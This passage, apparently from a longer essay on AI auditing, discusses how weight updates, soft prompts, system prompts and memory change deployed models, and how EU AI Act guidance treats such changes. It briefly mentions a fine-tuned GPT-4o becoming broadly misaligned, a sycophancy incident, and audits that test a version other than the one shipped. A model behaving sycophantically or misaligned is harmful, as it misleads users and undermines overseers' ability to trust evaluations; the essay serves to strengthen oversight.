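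Other systems update some of their weights while in use, like the agent that turns its experience into LoRA updates. The auditor should compare a snapshot of the live weights with the released weights, with both models given the same context. If the system discards its updates at the end of a session, someone has to take the snapshot before then. If each user has a separate set of updates, the auditor faces the same problems of number, privacy and cost as with stored text, and changes to weights are harder to read than text.

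A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that a developer trains and places in the context as if they were tokens. The model's weights stay the same, so a weight diff is zero. A text diff doesn't help either, because the vectors don't correspond to words. The auditor has to run the model with and without the vectors and compare the activations or answers.

### What triggers a new review?

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and another for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A new prompt or memory feature matters much more under the rules for high-risk systems.

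A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can become legally responsible for the result as its "provider". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk for this to happen. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses one third of the computation used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

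Writing a prompt or storing text in a memory involves no training, so neither comes near the threshold. The guidelines' section on modifiers doesn't mention prompts or memory. The threshold is only indicative and the guidelines aren't binding, but a prompt or memory feature is unlikely to count. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning doesn't count either. However, the amount of computation is a poor proxy for how much behaviour changes. The insecure-code training that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned would have used a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original model.

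The Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after the main pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. An update therefore doesn't create a new model that needs new documentation, but the developer must keep the existing documentation up to date. If the model is advanced enough to pose systemic risk, the developer must also assess that risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. A major memory feature could reasonably fall under this duty, although the guidelines don't list it as a trigger.

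A high-risk system needs a new assessment if a change to it is a "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank, describes a case in which a personnel department uses vendor-provided settings to change how a recruiting system weights its criteria and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. CERRE notes that this may change the system's risks even though no code or training data has changed. Whether it counts as substantial depends largely on whether the original assessment anticipated such changes.

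Another of CERRE's cases is close to a context-only change. A hospital uses one system to estimate patients' surgical risk, and a ward monitor uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds. The vendor updates the risk model within a plan declared in advance, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. The monitor itself hasn't changed, so a diff of its weights would be zero, but it may perform worse because nobody validated it on the updated model's scores.

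A prompt can also bring a company under the high-risk rules for the first time. A company that puts a prompt template around a general-purpose chatbot to make it rank CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE stresses that the new purpose triggers this, not any technical change. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a company that creates an agent to sift CVs. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification also treat several connected systems or agents with a joint high-risk purpose as one system, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting the work between them.

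These duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Mondaq. In June 2026, CERRE was still waiting for the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification.

Until then, much depends on the developers' own policies. The Grok incident of May 2025 shows that a review process for prompt edits helps only if nobody can bypass it. After the sycophancy incident, OpenAI made promises mainly about new versions of a model, but its first response had been to edit the system prompt. A review policy therefore also needs a procedure for urgent changes to the context.

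A simpler rule would apply each evaluation's results only to the exact system tested. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, argues for this rule for quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that it takes fewer resources to run. Developers often test the full-precision model and release a compressed one. In Ferrara's tests on several open models, the compressed versions still refused harmful requests and chose the unbiased answer in multiple-choice questions, but about a quarter of their answers to open-ended questions contained stereotypes.

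The share stayed between about 24 and 27 percent at all the compression levels Ferrara examined, which doesn't show that bias rises steadily with compression. He says that whether it rises at all depends on which model does the judging. His argument doesn't depend on a rise, because an evaluation is evidence about the version tested. He asks evaluators to record that version's precision and configuration. Some of the builds he examined were 3 to 14 times more compressed than their nominal precision suggested, so labels can be misleading.

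Ferrara writes about precision, but the same reasoning applies to context. In the invented example above, a report that listed only the new weights would give a failure rate of 1 percent. If it also had to list the system prompt and the memory snapshot, a reader could see that the evaluator tested the model with an empty memory, while users were getting the version that fails 12 percent of the time.
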